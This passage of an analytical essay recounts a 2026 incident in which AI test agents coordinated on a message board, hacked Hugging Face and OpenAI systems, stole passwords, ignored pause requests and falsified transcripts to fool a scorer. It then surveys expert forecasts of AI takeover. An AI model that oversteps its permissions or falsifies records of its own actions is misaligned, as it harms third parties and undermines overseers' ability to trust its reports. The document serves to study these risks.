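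The attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, was part of this effort. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had used the message board for at least four hours beforehand. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data.

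The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its own task. But agents sometimes interfered with each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

A few agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

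METR also found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications it saw were small trials, though it couldn't rule out larger ones that were better hidden. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

### Sixty-eight days

OpenAI's agents had been misusing the same system since the spring. One left a message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how important it was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests.

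Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and reported the break-in publicly three days later. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. An alarm led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and the same day the agents gained control of a group of its research computers. On 20 July, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI connected that attack with its own problem. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

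The May observations were warning signs because they came while OpenAI could still have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. People had some of the evidence but didn't respond to it, as Betts found with sudden military attacks.

### What people had foreseen

Cheating itself was not surprising, and OpenAI's report cites a famous boat-racing program that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than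 a hundredfold. Both claims are probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI was judging its own safeguards after it knew what to look for.

Hardly anyone seems to have expected the agents to cooperate. They had different tasks, and an agent that optimized only its own score would not have sacrificed it for others. OpenAI suspects that the agents learned to cooperate in training that allowed them to work in teams. A risk analyst who assumed that each agent had a small, independent chance of misbehaving would have badly underestimated the danger, because one agent's message could recruit hundreds of others.

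People also misjudged the agents' motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. In its August report, OpenAI still called looking up solutions a main cause of the incident, although METR found that the agents already had the flags and were mostly looking for information about the scorer. A company that thought the agents were looking for answers might protect its answer files and leave the scorer exposed.

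METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't question the main model involved, and covered only the period up to 13 July. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to BetaKit, Christiano predicts that people will soon depend on AI in this way to follow large parts of AI development. If an investigator's AI assistant had the same faults as the models under investigation, the investigator might never find out what had happened.

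### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff or contractors had set up incorrectly. Some of these tests took place as early as April, and months passed between the first break-in and the discovery. According to Anadolu Agency, harmful software published by one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 computer systems. These incidents make it harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on one company's unusual model.

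The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, looked for similar behaviour in a simulation. It used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and switched off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks. The Next Web reported in September that Astra attacked targets outside its task, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The more capable model behaved worse, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend. Astra may also behave quite differently for people who use it with the filters on.

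### Most of a takeover, or a bad way to take a test?

Christiano and Wiblin think the Hugging Face case included most of the steps of an attempted takeover. In his first lecture, Christiano said that the events of recent months were roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad happened. The agents had gathered resources, recruited helpers, falsified records and taken control of part of the company that ran them, and each step had made the next one easier.

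A more limited reading is that the agents were acting to pass a test, and people stopped them. OpenAI said in July that the agents had acted without malice, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents gained no points from the attack, and nothing OpenAI or METR found suggests that they were acting to gain lasting power over people.

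Some versions of this reading go too far. Fortune suggested that the agents didn't know they were hacking, but the reasoning OpenAI later published includes an agent calling the attack "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. The claim that people stopped the agents is also only partly right. Many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and those still active spent another week inside OpenAI's systems.

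The two readings share most of the facts but differ on whether an agent would stop once it had its score or go on to protect that score from people. The July agents' behaviour can't settle this, because most already had the right flag but believed it wasn't enough, so nobody saw what they would have done once they were sure of success. Researchers could test this by giving agents a secure high score and plenty of time, and watching whether they kept looking for more control.

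### Learning about systems that don't exist yet

Tests have an advantage over real incidents because researchers also know how many times the behaviour did not occur. Roth and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 opened the planted folder in 27 of 88 runs without a warning. Nobody can calculate such a rate for companies' everyday use of AI, because companies don't report every case and may not notice them all.

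But a test with a few dozen runs can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, researchers have a 92% chance of not seeing it in 88 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Among 20,000 agents, the same behaviour would occur about 20 times. A single agent was enough to start the message board. Testing agents one at a time would also have missed how they influenced one another.

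Incidents can reveal behaviour that no one had designed a test for. Before July, researchers could have tested whether agents would sacrifice their own scores for strangers only if they had thought of the question. Now they can build a test for it and repeat it with each new model. A single incident is enough to refute the claim that AI agents never organise an attack without human direction, though it can't show how often they would.

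The known incidents are probably the clumsier ones. The July agents overloaded a service, left more than 70,000 messages and files behind and attacked a company that noticed. A more capable system might cause fewer known incidents because it behaved better or because it was better at avoiding discovery. A fall in known incidents would therefore be good news only if researchers could show that they were still catching most incidents, for instance by secretly planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors found.

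## Expert probabilities and the record of past forecasts

Most of the probabilities people quote for an AI takeover come from asking experts, because nobody can calculate one from how often today's AI systems misbehave. Some of these experts have also made forecasts about AI progress that can now be checked, which gives a rough idea of how far to trust them.

### Three ways to ask about extinction

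In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that different groups of respondents got different versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

| Cause they asked about | People who answered | Median | Mean |
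|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The medians and means differ because a few people gave very high answers. If seven people answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 70%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 16%. A journalist would have a source for writing that researchers put the risk at either 5% or 16%, though many researchers hold neither view.

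Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about AI causing the disaster in any way. Another group had done the same in 2022. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, since mentioning loss of control probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made almost no difference. Researchers may think any disaster would come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

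Wording affected dates even more. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Respondents also expected machines to master every task in 17 years when asked for the year matching a given probability, but in 34 years when asked for the probability for a given year. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw the odds of some rare events.

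Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took part in their survey. About 38% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The share among everyone invited would be about 6% if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, and 91% if all of them would have, though neither extreme is likely. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague and offered $50 so that worried people would not be the only ones to reply, and they found no sign of a large bias.

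The survey also covered pace and surprise. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them at every task, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Most therefore expected a takeoff lasting years or decades. About 82% thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. By contrast, taking action to gain power was the only one of the 11 listed traits that the median researcher thought less likely than not.

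### What are they worried about?

A single probability of catastrophe can also hide disagreement about how it would happen. In a survey published in 2021, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios included a sudden takeover like Bostrom's, Christiano's "whimper" and "bang", war, and deliberate misuse. The researchers rated no scenario as clearly more likely than the others, and most had little confidence in their answers.

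Part of the problem was the survey's definition, which covered any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this included a nuclear war that an AI system could have prevented if someone had built it. One respondent later recalled not knowing whether to count such cases. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think now.

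A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of 3,718 answers. The alignment and control of AI came up in 4.0%, existential risk in 3.4%, and disempowerment in 1.0%, about as often as the fear that AI progress might stall.

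Karanam concludes that few researchers are preoccupied with an apocalypse. This can be consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud and fake news, which already exist. When AI Impacts asked about specific dangers over the next 30 years, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

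### Superforecasters and specialists

AI researchers know the technology, but few have any special skill at forecasting. So in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists in various global risks together with 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. In the results, published in 2023, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer.

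Each group had a possible bias. Many of the specialists had chosen to work on catastrophic risks, so they were probably more worried than most people from the start. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions resolved within a year or two, where it is usually right to predict that nothing dramatic will happen.

The institute now also runs a panel of several hundred experts, whom it surveys regularly. Many of the questions concern the next few years, so the panel should gradually build a record that others can check.

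### One expert, several probabilities

News reports in November 2026 repeated two of Christiano's estimates from September, a 4% risk within one year and a 15% risk within three. Both figures come from the last paragraph of his LessWrong post, *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that his appointment was announced on 9 September.

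His statement is about the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He called the figures "all-things-considered", so they presumably account for efforts to prevent it. They also imply that the yearly risk grows, because a steady 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the risk has to average about 6% a year in the second and third years.

He gave a much higher figure in his first Hinton Lecture two months later. According to Wiblin, he said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also said that there was no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to base a number on, and that another person might say 10% or 90%.

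Other figures from that month are for different events. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026), a Bulgarian article based partly on a report in Futurism, quotes Christiano as giving a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally within a year.

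Other researchers' estimates vary in the same way. Kokotajlo gave two very different numbers in one answer on Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave an estimate for the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Probability |
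|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2024 | AI kills everyone | Not stated | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2024 | Some sort of catastrophe | Not stated | About 70% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
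| Christiano, November 2026 | AI able to overthrow the government exists, if nobody slows down | One year | One in three |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Misaligned AI prevents normal life | One year | Perhaps 20% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies go as fast as they can | Not stated | About 50% |

The coin-flip estimate is consistent with the 15% estimate because it assumes the most reckless path. For example, if the risk were 50% on that path and 10% with more careful companies and governments, a one in eight chance of taking the reckless path would make the overall risk 15%.

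The "maybe 20%" is harder to explain, since it is five times the September figure of 4% for the same length of time. It covers a broader event that includes collateral damage, but Christiano has also become more worried. Infobae reports that over those two months he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he had little confidence in. Even if the whole danger depended on such an acceleration, that change alone would raise the 4% to only a little over 5%.

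Christiano also told his audience in Toronto that the most likely cause of death for most of them was an AI accident. This could be true even if the risk were only about one in five, because cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths there. If AI killed 20% of the audience and a quarter of the rest died of cancer, each would account for 20% of the deaths.

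When one expert endorses another's estimate, the endorsement is not a second independent estimate. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". He was responding to a figure already in the news, and might have given a different one if a reporter had asked for his own.

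Experts' jobs may also affect what they say. Infobae cites Gizmodo's point that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Christiano's position could also lead him to understate the risk. Some readers of his September statement thought he had softened it because he was becoming a director. In the discussion below the statement, he said he owned no shares in OpenAI.

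### Where the arguments part

Experts who have read the same research can still give probabilities that differ a hundredfold. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026 to find the reasons. They used language models to divide each argument into facts, forecasts, definitions, values and claims about cause and effect. They then compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk and identified the root disagreements, those that didn't result from another disagreement.

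About 40% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% facts and 11% values. Facts made up a larger share, 39%, of what the speakers relied on. On the whole, the guests agreed about what AI can do now and wanted humanity to survive, but they disagreed about what would happen next.

Koçak and colleagues' comparison of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy shows how much can depend on pace. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with other technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep learning and rewriting themselves until nobody can guarantee that they are safe. Settling this disagreement would also resolve four of their others, but they would still disagree about whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun thinks many good AI systems would make recovery possible, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be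 no second chance.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the arguments they give in an interview may not be the reasons they hold their views. Two human reviewers checked how well the models had recorded 200 arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this check did not cover how well the models had compared the arguments.

A 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute supports the main finding, though. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to understand one another. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. But when the institute asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about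 how soon AI would be dangerous rather than whether it would be.

### Too late and too early

Experts have usually underestimated how well AI systems would score on tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of them by June 2022, but it solved 50%. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

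The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts made a similar mistake. They gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by about 2045. That 2045 date already looks far too late, though mathematicians have yet to check many of the proofs that AI produced in 2026. The same researchers expected AI to take 17 years to become able to wire a new house, and nothing has made that estimate look wrong. They may have underestimated how quickly AI would learn to reason but been right about physical work.

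Experts have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within about five years AI would be better at reading scans. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. AI did become good at recognising many diseases in images, but radiologists do much more than that, and hospitals adopt new tools slowly.

Between 2020 and early 2025, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the arrival of the first general AI system moved from around the 2050s to about 2030, as forecasters reacted to a few years of rapid progress. By the end of 2025, the median was later again, at roughly 2033.

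*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it is so specific. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025. It found that most of the predictions that didn't involve numbers were on schedule, but measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For instance, in the scenario AI agents scored 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best actual score that August was about 75%. At 65% of the original pace, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, around March 2028 instead of March 2027.

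The scenario's dates weren't every author's best guess, either. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, co-author Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If no such AI has arrived by the end of 2027, the scenario will have been wrong about the year, an outcome Alexander considers more likely than not. He also gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of these jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them.

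Christiano's dates, by contrast, have moved earlier. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that would capture most of a star's energy, had a 15% chance of existing by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. By November 2026 he saw a reasonable chance of AI much better than people at almost everything within a year. He also saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Changing a forecast after being surprised is sensible, but it doesn't show that the new forecast will be better.

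### Does a good record on benchmarks help?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants in its tournament on the questions whose answers were known by then. Those who thought a catastrophe likely had been no more accurate about the near term than those who thought it unlikely, so their forecasting record is not a reason to give their warnings more weight.

One reason may be that test scores are mostly evidence about the first step in a chain like Carlsmith's, whether very capable AI will arrive. A mathematics test doesn't measure whether an AI system would try to take over or whether people could stop it.

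Changes in researchers' answers to the AI Impacts surveys are consistent with this. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

Waiting to see what happens won't quickly show whose forecast is better. Christiano puts the chance of catastrophe over three years at 15%, while a sceptic might put it at 1%. If there has been no catastrophe by September 2029, the sceptic will have given that result a 99% chance and Christiano 85%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then favour the sceptic by only 54% to 46%.

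Forecasts of smaller events could show sooner which side is more accurate, if the two sides could agree on which events matter. The worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 experiment spent much of their time looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. They expected that answering even the best question would close only about a twentieth of the gap between them.
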